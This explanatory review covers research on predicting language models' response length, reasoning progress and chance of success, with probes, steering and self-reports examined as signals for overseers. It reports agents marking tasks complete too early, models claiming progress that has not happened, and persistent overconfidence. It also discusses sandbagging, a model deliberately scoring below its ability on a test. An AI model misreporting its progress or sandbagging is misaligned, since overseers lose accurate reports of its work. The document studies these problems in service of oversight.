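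The entropy-guided predictor's advantage doesn't hold for reasoning tasks on every model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, its error on these tasks was 134 tokens, compared with 124 for TRAIL. TRAIL also had the lower error with the 3-billion-parameter model. A second version of the entropy-guided predictor also uses the response as it is generated. After 32 tokens, its error on the reasoning tasks had fallen from 134 to 119.

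Shi and colleagues argue that ForeLen does not separate the quality of a predictor from how predictable the model and tasks are. When they kept the model, prompts and sampling settings fixed, an entropy-guided predictor had about the same error as several other designs.

The most accurate of these systems is probably the one that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Length Value Model*. It is a language model in its own right, which reads the prompt and the response so far and, after every token, estimates

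V = −(1 − γ^r)

where r is again the remaining length and γ is a number slightly below 1. V is close to 0 near the end of a response and approaches −1 when a lot remains. With γ = 0.997, a value that Zhang and colleagues use for one family of models, 100 remaining tokens give −0.26, 1,000 give −0.95 and 2,000 give −0.998. This keeps a few enormous responses from dominating the training, but it also makes very long responses hard to tell apart. For models that write more, they use γ = 0.9998, which moves the problem out to much greater lengths.

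From the prompt alone, the largest version (32 billion parameters) had an average relative error of 9.8% on mathematics, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on general instructions. The smallest version (1.5 billion) had errors of 17.0%, 29.0% and 33.0%. These scores compare the forecast with an average over 64 responses to the same prompt, so they leave out most of the error floor. In a separate test against single responses to mathematics problems, the error was 26.9%, compared with 32.6% for the entropy-guided predictor. Partway through a response, the error was 15.1%, compared with 26.7% for the entropy-guided predictor.

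These are good forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about what the original model represents. The Length Value Model processes the text with its own layers, so it is closer to an outside forecaster than to a probe. It may predict the length from the text without using the original model's hidden states.

### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to take back something they have written. If a probe tracks how much work is left, its estimate should rise at that point. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Across 55 uses of "Wait", the estimated remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average, and it rose in 95% of cases. Of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses, "Wait" had the largest average jump.

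For comparison, they took 100 other tokens for each "Wait", from similar positions in responses where the probe was about equally accurate. At these tokens the estimate fell by 0.7 on average, close to the fall of 1 expected from a correct forecast.

In the example that Merzouk and colleagues print, the model had just given an answer of "25 years old", and the probe's estimate of the remaining length had fallen to 7 tokens. The estimate rose to 71 at the paragraph break and 277 at "Wait", which was the right direction but still far below the 802 tokens that remained. An error this large isn't extreme among the 55 cases, because 53 of them came from the quarter of responses where the probe was least accurate.

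Another, simpler explanation for the jump is that the probe responds to the word "Wait" itself, since a hidden state contains information about the current word. If "Wait" usually came well before the end in the training responses, the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears, regardless of the argument. The comparison tokens don't rule this out, because they match each "Wait" on position and accuracy but are different words. Comparing uses of "Wait" that lead to a long correction with uses that lead to a short one could separate the two explanations, since a probe that responds only to the word would jump by about the same amount in both.

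Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Length Value Model, whose estimates tend to rise at "wait", "think" and "try" and fall at "therefore" and "clearly". The same doubt applies, because that model also takes the words as input.

A jump in the estimate that depends only on the word can still be useful. Liu and colleagues showed, by swapping words, that a single token can greatly change how long a model goes on, so a correct forecast should sometimes change at one word. But an overseer who treats a rising estimate as an alarm would want to know whether the probe detects anything that a search for the word "Wait" would miss.

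### Changing the length by changing the hidden states

A probe's weights define the direction in hidden-state space along which its estimate rises fastest. Merzouk and colleagues moved Llama's hidden states along this direction while it answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. At layer 24 of 32, the largest push towards "less remaining" in their preferred range shortened responses to 0.65 times their normal length, and the largest push the other way lengthened them to 1.21 times. Responses averaged 155 tokens with the first push, 283 with the second and 227 with no push. The text stayed fairly natural, as measured by the model itself, but Merzouk and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were still right.

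The results at other layers were much less consistent. At layer 8, a modest push towards "more remaining" made the responses shorter. At layer 16, the same push sent 67% of responses to the 1,024-token limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of pushes after seeing all the results. They also didn't try pushes in random directions, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

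Sheng and colleagues got a similar effect in reasoning models, but found the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for easy problems from the average for harder ones. Moving the hidden states along this direction changed the length of the reasoning but left the length of the final answer about the same. Pushing towards "harder" made the marker that closes the reasoning less likely, and pushing the other way made it more likely, which accounts for at least part of the effect.

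None of this shows that a model uses a length estimate when its hidden states are left unaltered. The direction might overlap with something else that affects length, such as a tendency to explain every step. Steering along it would then change the length even if the model never used the quantity that the probe reads. The steering experiment with Fuel Gauge has the same limitation. A stronger test would copy naturally occurring hidden states from one run into another, or remove the natural variation along the direction, and check whether the model stops at a different point.

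Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, copied hidden states between prompts for a narrower task. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Using two prompts that differed only in the requested number of words, they copied the hidden state just after the number from the prompt for the shorter sentence into the prompt for the longer one. The model then became much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. Three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, read the target length and responded most strongly just before the model reached it.

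The same heads work when the prompt only implies a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. When they replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with states from shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end for the third. So at least one large model uses an internal countdown when the text supplies a target length. A reasoning trace usually has no such target, and it is not yet known whether a model counts down to the end of its own reasoning.

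### The responses that never finished

*How Much is Left?* reports results only for responses that ended within 1,024 tokens. Merzouk and colleagues excluded the others from both training and testing because they didn't know T. For Llama, this removed at most 0.5% of responses on GSM8K, 15 to 16% on MATH, and 37.5% of training responses and 31% of test responses on OpenThoughts. They didn't keep the figures for the other two models.

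The long runs that matter most to an overseer are therefore missing, and the second probe never saw a case with more than 1,024 tokens remaining. The scores, including the error of 0.70 on OpenThoughts, also apply only to responses that end within the limit, and nobody knows in advance whether the response to a new prompt will be one of them. Merzouk and colleagues state that their results don't address "whether the model can tell that its generation will overrun".

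Dropping unfinished responses also makes the typical response look shorter than it is. Suppose six responses would take 300, 500, 700, 900, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, but a limit of 1,024 tokens cuts off the last two. The median and mean of the four finished responses are both 600 tokens. For all six at full length, the median is 800 and the mean is 1,733.

Statisticians call the last two responses censored because we know only that they are longer than 1,024 tokens. We can still find the median, because it depends on the lengths of the third and fourth responses and on the last two being longer, but we can't find the mean.

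*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses this idea to forecast from the question alone. For each token budget, its statistical model gives the chance that a response will have ended correctly, ended wrongly or not ended yet. The model trains on the exact length and result of each finished response, and on the fact that each unfinished response was still going at the limit. In one example, Qwen3-8B attempted the same number-theory question three times. It answered correctly after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and wrongly after 3,032 in another, and in the third it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096. The filter in *How Much is Left?* would have discarded the third attempt.

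The forecasts by Jiang and colleagues also stop at the token limit, because a response cut off there doesn't show how much longer it would have continued. Shi and colleagues found that a runaway response heavily skewed the lengths for one of their 300 prompts, and they argue that no forecaster could have predicted it from the prompt. A probe that reads the hidden states during the run might do better, but testing that would require letting such runs continue far past 1,024 tokens and keeping them in the data.

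## Training a model to report its progress while it reasons

Using a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. But if the model wrote a progress estimate into its reasoning trace every few paragraphs, ordinary software could display it as a progress bar. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) trained three small models to do this. The study first appeared in June 2025, and a revision in May 2026 changed the training method.

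### What "halfway" means

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues borrow their definition from research on search algorithms, which measures progress as the number of positions examined so far divided by the number examined by the end. For a reasoning trace with k tokens written, it becomes

progress = k / (k + E|τ|)

where E|τ| is the average length of the continuations the model might write from that point. Suppose a model has written 2,000 tokens. If 1,000 more follow, it was 67% of the way through, and if 6,000 more follow, it was at 25%. If the two are equally likely, the average continuation has 3,500 tokens and the formula gives 36%. Any report between 25% and 67% would then miss by 21 points on average.

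The training labels use only the continuation that occurred, because sampling many continuations at every point of every training trace would take a great deal of compute. The label at token k of a finished trace of m tokens is k/m, so it rises with every token, even when the reasoning brings the model no closer to an answer. If the model writes 3,000 tokens on an approach and then abandons it, those tokens count as progress.

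A reasoning trace can also continue long after the correct answer first appears. *DyCon*, a 2026 study of overlong reasoning, used a language model to find the first step containing the correct answer. The median was 43% of the way through the steps for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 33% for QwQ-32B. A perfectly accurate progress bar can therefore show less than half when the model has already reached the correct answer.

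### Position in the hidden states

Before training models to report their progress, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested whether hidden states already contained this kind of progress. They gave about 25,000 mathematics questions to three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen3-4B) and collected one reasoning trace per model for each question. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which tenth a token came from.

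The best probe read a middle layer of Qwen3-4B. It predicted the right tenth 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and missed by 1.1 tenths on average. Always choosing the fifth tenth would miss by 2.5 tenths on average. Adding the hidden states from the end of the question lowered the probe's accuracy slightly, to 34.8%.

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, independently built a progress bar from hidden states, without training the model to report anything. They fitted a linear regression to predict each token's relative position in the trace from the hidden states of models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and smoothed the estimates over time. They also shifted the hidden states in the direction that corresponds to being further along. On a problem about seating eight people round a table, the larger model was still expressing doubt after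 2,048 tokens, but with the shift it reached the right answer in 806. The regression data came from only 30 problems per benchmark, about six of which were for testing.

In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe another sign of a position signal, a pattern in the hidden states that completes exactly one turn over a reasoning chain.

A probe can predict progress fairly well just by estimating how much text comes before a token. Token 200 of a long trace is almost always in the first tenth, regardless of its content. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) addressed a similar concern about probes that recognize types of reasoning step. Relative position alone was informative, but classifiers using the hidden states did better for every type of step in all three models. That control doesn't work for progress probes, because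 relative position is what they predict. The fair comparison is with a rule that uses the number of tokens written so far and the usual length of the model's traces.

### Markers and masking

The training traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Software split each trace into paragraph-like segments and inserted a marker after each one, showing the percentage of the trace completed so far. A trace with segments of 200, 300 and 500 tokens would get the markers 20, 50 and 100. The three small models then learned to reproduce the marked traces, with each token inside a marker counting five times as much as an ordinary token.

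A model trained this way can learn to predict each progress marker from the earlier ones, without using the reasoning. If the marker at token 500 gives 10%, the whole trace must have 5,000 tokens, so the marker at token 1,000 should give 20%. Even without that arithmetic, a model that has seen 10%, 20% and 30% can guess 40% from the spacing. This shortcut works during training because the earlier markers are always right. In real use they are the model's own guesses, so a first report twice as high as it should be would make all the later ones too high as well.

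To discourage this, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues hid some of the earlier markers during training, each with the same probability, which rose gradually from 0 to 50%. The model then had to rely more on the text between the markers. But masking only weakens the shortcut, because a single correct marker is enough to work out the total length. With four earlier markers and a 50% chance of hiding each, at least one stays visible 15 times out of 16.

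Masking helped Qwen3-4B most. Its error on three sets of mathematics questions fell from 0.237 to 0.161, the lowest of any model in the study. Early in a run, an error of 16 percentage points greatly changes the implied wait. If a model reports 36% after 2,000 tokens when the true figure is 20%, a user would expect about 3,600 more tokens and get 8,000.

### Comparing the reports with a token counter

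The baselines in the revised version divide the number of tokens written so far by the average length of a trace and cap the result at 100%. They ignore the content of the reasoning. One baseline uses the average over all the test traces, and the others use the mean or median for each benchmark or type of task. The table gives the errors on mathematics and on logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which were not part of the training.

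| Model | Masking | Mathematics: reports | Mathematics: mean length | Puzzles: reports | Puzzles: mean length | Puzzles: median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | no | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | no | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.265 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | yes | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
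| Qwen3-4B | no | 0.237 | 0.234 | 0.193 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.061 |

On mathematics, the mean-length baseline, which isn't demanding, beat the reports in three of the six rows and nearly tied them in a fourth. If the markers are spread evenly along the trace, always reporting 50% would give an error of about 0.25 without using any information about the trace, and three of the six sets of reports had larger errors than that.

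Masked DeepScaleR's small advantage is doubtful. The paper's main results give its error as 0.295 instead of 0.218, and the text describes the masked and unmasked versions as nearly tied, which fits the higher figure. At 0.295, it would do worse than all the length averages. So only masked Qwen3-4B clearly beats the baseline, with an error about a third lower.

On the puzzles, the baselines won every comparison, often by a wide margin. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues point out that nobody could use these baselines during a run, because they depend on the lengths of the finished test traces. But an operator with records of similar runs could approximate them, as long as the tasks stayed the same.

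The smallest errors on the puzzles look odd. An error of 0.008 requires trace lengths to differ from their median by less than 2% on average, but *Robust Length Prediction* found differences of 11 to 18% between repeated runs of a single prompt. Many of the puzzle runs may have stopped at the same token limit, especially since the models' accuracy was near chance. If so, the baseline was measuring the distance to a cutoff that the reasoning could not have revealed, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the reports. In that case, the puzzles also can't show whether progress reporting carries over to new kinds of reasoning.

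A progress report is sensitive to content if it responds to what the model has worked out, not just to the amount of text. The puzzle results give no evidence of this. Masked Qwen3-4B's result on mathematics is better evidence, but the model may only be distinguishing easy questions from hard ones and then counting tokens, as with the probes that Sheng and colleagues tested on MATH. Ruling this out would require a baseline with its own length estimate for each question, like the countdown that Merzouk and colleagues used to test their remaining-length probe.

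The last baseline extrapolates from the model's own previous marker. If the model reported 20% at token 2,000, the implied total is 10,000 tokens, so the baseline predicts 22% at token 2,200. For masked Qwen3-4B on mathematics, this baseline's error was 0.168, barely above the 0.162 for the model's own reports, and on the puzzles the two errors were equal. The text between markers evidently changed the implied total very little. Small corrections could still add up over a long trace, and the paper includes 16 examples from masked DeepScaleR in which the reported progress falls.

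*UPAIR* (2026) tracks whether the model's hidden states are still developing from one reasoning step to the next, so a trace can count as stagnating even as it gets longer.

The markers also become part of the model's input, so a marker of 90% may itself cause the model to finish. One could test this by changing a marker from 40% to 80%, letting the model continue and checking whether the trace gets shorter.

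### The cost in accuracy

Models that learned to report progress became worse at mathematics. In the first version of the study, DeepScaleR's accuracy stayed at 63% on MATH500 but fell from 80% to 62.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, and from 22% to 13% on a selection of olympiad problems. The AMC23 figure is rough because the drop amounts to only seven answers.

As a control in the revised version, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same traces without the markers, and much of the loss still occurred. They suggest that the short training window contributed, since the models saw at most 2,048 tokens at a time, while their own traces can run past 16,000. Learning to imitate another model's reasoning may also have disrupted reasoning patterns that worked well for them.

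The markers still had some effect of their own, but it differed between models. Compared with unmasked reporting, masking improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy and slightly reduced Qwen3-4B's. It is therefore still unknown how much accuracy a well-trained model would lose from adding reports if the training window were long enough for its traces.

### Longer traces

Progress estimates got worse as traces got longer. The probes showed this most clearly, because Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained them only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens. On longer traces, the best Qwen3-4B probe's accuracy fell from 35.9% to 21.2%. The corresponding DeepScaleR probe's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1%, and its estimates were off by an average of 3.0 tenths, compared with 2.5 for always guessing the fifth tenth.

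Part of the reason is probably that no training trace exceeded 16,000 tokens. In those traces, token 12,000 is always at least 75% of the way through, but in a trace of 32,000 tokens it is only 37.5% of the way through. A probe that has learned to associate late positions with the end will therefore predict the end far too early. Qwen3-4B went past 16,000 tokens on a quarter of the test questions.

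The written reports had the same weakness. In the first version, DeepScaleR's reports had an error of 0.140 on correctly solved traces below 16,000 tokens and 0.332 on longer ones. On long traces that ended in a wrong answer, the error was 0.511, about twice that of a progress bar fixed at 50%. The model often reached 100% too soon and then reported figures above 100%.

Adding random noise to the training labels reduced the error on long, correctly solved traces to about 0.20. Noise makes the earlier markers a less reliable guide to the total length, so it may have worked for the same reason as masking.

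### How much of the error is unavoidable?

The lowest error a progress report can achieve depends on how much the possible continuations differ. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this variation by cutting traces off and letting the model continue each one several times, a technique that *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes as standard in studies of reasoning. For each of the three original models, they cut 500 traces at six points each and sampled eight continuations from each of the 3,000 resulting prefixes. Each continuation implies a value for progress at the cut, and the spread of the eight values shows how ambiguous the correct report was.

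For Qwen3-4B the average dispersion was 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, the lowest of the three. Halfway through a trace, this means the remaining length varies by about 11%. The best reports had an error of 0.161, six times as large, so most of the error comes from failing to predict a length that was already fairly settled rather than from randomness in the continuations.

The gap leaves room for improvement, but a quick method may not be able to close it. Running the model to the end several times from each prefix could approach the floor, but would take more compute than finishing the original run. The floor also applies to the original Qwen3-4B, and fine-tuning on another model's traces may have made its reasoning more variable. However, the dispersion would have to rise a great deal to account for an error of 0.161.

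Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more stable progress, but their evidence comes from only three models in two families. Another possible explanation is that Qwen models reason in a regular way. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes trace length in Qwen3 and QwQ as "a stable stylistic default", whereas models derived from DeepSeek-R1 write longer traces when they struggle with a problem.

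The low figure may not hold outside mathematics either. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) also restarted traces partway through. On mathematics, continuations from the halfway point averaged 1.16 times the length of the original remainder. On graduate-level science questions, with a smaller model, they averaged 1.45 times the length, or 4,803 tokens instead of 3,305. A science trace halfway to its original ending would therefore be only about 41% of the way to the end of an average continuation.

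### Asking deployed models where they are

Developers of agents often rely on progress reports from models that weren't trained to give them, and many agent frameworks use these reports to help decide whether a task continues or stops. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports in simulated customer service. Models had to end each reply with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct stage by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the simulated system, so progress here means what the agent has achieved, not how many tokens it has generated.

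OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the stage correctly at more than 90% of checkpoints before acting and 87 to 89% after completion, but only 6 to 12% in the middle of the task. Among the five models that did worst in the middle, most wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already left, but 10 to 18% marked the task complete too early. In one run, GPT-5.5 ended the task with the customer's connection at 27.5 megabits per second, although the goal was at least 200.

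Newer models made different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint in the middle of the task but at only 48% of those after completion, where its wrong tags gave an earlier stage. (These figures ignore an extra wrapper around its replies, which made every tag invalid under the strict rules.) Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also less accurate at the end than in the middle. An operator who relied on these reports would tend to keep finished runs going. With the older models, the greater danger is that the report hardly changes as the work advances.

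Progress can also be undone, which the token formula cannot express. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulated household tasks to test eight models that process both images and text. If the task is to put a key on a table, for example, dropping the key on the way undoes the progress made by picking it up. The simulation sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier result without an error message, so the models had to detect the problem from what they saw. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed setbacks, and they overestimated their progress more in the later stages of a task.

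## Asking models whether they will succeed

Besides asking an agent to report its progress, one can ask a model for its chance of success before it starts, which amounts to asking how hard the task is for that model. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected forecasts of success in three coding experiments. The models gave them before single tasks, during a series of paid contracts and after every step of a long task.

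### Ranking tasks well and still expecting too much

Discrimination is the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the share of tasks solved. A model can have good discrimination and still be very overconfident.

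| Task | Stated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | solved |
| B | 90% | failed |
| C | 85% | solved |
| D | 80% | failed |
| E | 75% | failed |
| F | 70% | failed |

Two solved tasks and four failed ones make eight pairs. The solved task has the higher forecast in seven of them (the exception is C against B), so the AUROC is 0.875. But the average forecast is 82.5% and the model solved 33% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 49 points. Lowering every forecast by 49 points would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC unchanged. A constant forecast of 33% would also remove the overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

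*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's attempts at 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's forecasts of its chance of success averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, though this estimate is rough because there were so few successes. The model solved six of the 26 conjectures with forecasts of 70% or more, and three of the other 61. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to choose which conjectures to give the model, but not to estimate how many it would solve.

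### Single coding tasks

In the first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They used one prompt to ask for the chance of solving a task in a single attempt and a separate prompt to ask for the solution. In the first prompt, they warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

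For reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers set the reasoning budget to zero so that the model could not solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. The results therefore apply to these models only with reasoning switched off.

Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning, though most discriminated better than chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

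### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment gave the forecasts consequences. The model received nine contracts, one after another, each for a BigCodeBench task. For each contract it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. If p is the true chance of success, the expected value of accepting is

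p · $1 + (1 − p) · (−$1) = $(2p − 1)

so a contractor who only wants to maximize expected profit should accept whenever p is above 0.5. A model that believes its chance is 80% expects to make 60 cents. If its true chance is 30%, it will lose 40 cents on average.

In the six-task example, every forecast is above 50%, so the model would accept all six contracts and lose $2. If it accepted only contracts with forecasts of at least 85%, it would take A, B and C and make $1. Its ranking of the tasks is good enough to make money, even though its percentages are too high.

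Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, got a slightly modified set. Half of all contracts were solvable, so accepting everything and declining everything both had an expected profit of zero, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract. Because the same tasks were easy or hard for all the original models, a model could have done well with a general sense of which tasks are hard, without knowing anything particular about itself.

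Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, and the prompt told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate stayed about the same over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts. Its acceptance rate reached the ideal of about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

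The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so more capable models weren't always better at learning from failure. Every model remained overconfident, and average forecasts were still above 50% at the ninth contract.

Most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. Discrimination improved only slightly for most models, didn't improve for Sonnet 3.5 and got worse for several of the smaller ones. A model also learned the outcome of a contract only if it accepted it, so it could find out when it had been too bold but not when it had been too cautious.

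### Are the decisions rational?

Bad decisions could come from bad probability estimates or from failing to use good ones. To tell which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted contracts only when its stated chance of success was above some threshold, which could vary with the model's profit so far. With the best-fitting threshold for each profit level, this rule matched nearly all the decisions of every model.

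The thresholds also imply how much each model values money. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so the possible gain and the possible loss, each weighted by its chance, must balance:

q · [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − q) · [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

where u(w) is the value, or utility, of having w dollars. The scale is arbitrary, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts only above 70%. Then 0.7 · 1 = 0.3 · [0 − u(−1)], which gives u(−1) ≈ −2.33, so losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk averse at every level of profit. This explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could cause a large drop in acceptances, as many of them fell below a high threshold. Some of this caution may come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

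Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the losses came from the probabilities being too high. Part of their test required utility to rise with profit, but any set of thresholds between 0 and 1 would meet this requirement. The equation makes each increase in u equal to the previous increase times (1 − q)/q, which is positive for all such thresholds. The evidence for rationality is therefore the close match between forecasts and decisions, which the format may partly explain. The model wrote both in a single line with the percentage first, so it could have based the decision on the number it had just written.

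If inflated probabilities are the problem, correcting them should help, but the threshold may have to change too. A model that has learned to accept a contract only when it forecasts at least a 75% chance of success, because its forecasts are inflated, would turn down good contracts once its forecasts became accurate.

The same overconfidence would make sandbagging harder, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, predicts it can solve 90 and has a target score of 45. It would deliberately fail half of the questions it predicts it can solve and get about 30 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

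### Estimates during a long task

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent must fix by editing a code repository. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and they rarely reached that limit. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The prompt said that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not whether the model solved the task.

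All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became much less overconfident. The final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Reasoning models were no better than the others, and some were worse.

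The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in a task and later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. After ten calls, for example, confidence might be 90% in a run that will succeed and 60% in one that will fail, but after forty more calls the second might also reach 90%. These estimates would have been most informative to an overseer fairly early in the run.

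### Newer models

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the run, the second agent could read only the task and the repository. During the run, it reviewed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, and afterwards it reviewed the finished code change. The table gives the average estimates.

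| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Here confidence fell during the run, whereas it rose with the Sonnet models. The drop did little to predict the outcome. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 on runs that failed. They then rose from 17% to 61% when the agent reviewed the finished change instead of the partial run. Confidence seems to depend heavily on what the agent is shown and how the question is worded. For instance, the mid-run prompt included a question about signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

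Discrimination was weak throughout. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the run to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the finished work helped.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad changes, so subtracting a constant would have worked about as well. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad changes, which is more useful for telling the two apart, though again the sample is too small to be sure.

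Other 2026 results also show overconfidence, but to very different degrees. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 to 15 points too high, while those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 to 41 points too high. Yang and colleagues tested models on simulated household tasks. The models first forecast almost complete success and lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked, but they were still overconfident at the end.

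### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A model's predictions of its own success can get a good AUROC just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. An overseer watching a single run also needs to know whether that attempt is going worse than is typical for the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures these two abilities separately for a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In the first few steps, the untrained agent's confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. The AUROC for separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task was at most 0.61.

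Over whole runs, the agent's confidence scored about 0.65 at predicting success within a task. A baseline that used only the step count, giving later steps a lower chance of success, did better, scoring 0.68 to 0.75.

### Probes for success

A model's hidden states might contain a better forecast than the one it gives when asked. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. The probes made a forecast only when their confidence was above a threshold, set so that forecasts were right about 90% of the time on earlier examples. Otherwise, the model continued as usual. On a set of harmless and malicious requests, the probes forecast whether the model would refuse. They made a forecast for 83% of the requests, and more than 90% of those forecasts were right.

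The same method's accuracy was close to chance when it forecast wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it. Unlike a refusal, a correct answer depends on the facts as well as the model.

Probes did better on mathematics, where a question's difficulty is often easier to see. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before the first token of the response. They balanced the data so that half the answers were right. Across three sets of problems, the probes predicted success with 60 to 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But BERT, an older language model that read only the text, came within 2 to 7 points of the probes in every case. Much of the signal is therefore in the question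 itself.

Seeing more of the response often improved the probe's accuracy little. On olympiad problems, its accuracy for Llama was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% at the end of the response. Afzal and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, and the olympiad responses averaged about 400, so some were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The probe may therefore have been predicting length as well as correctness.

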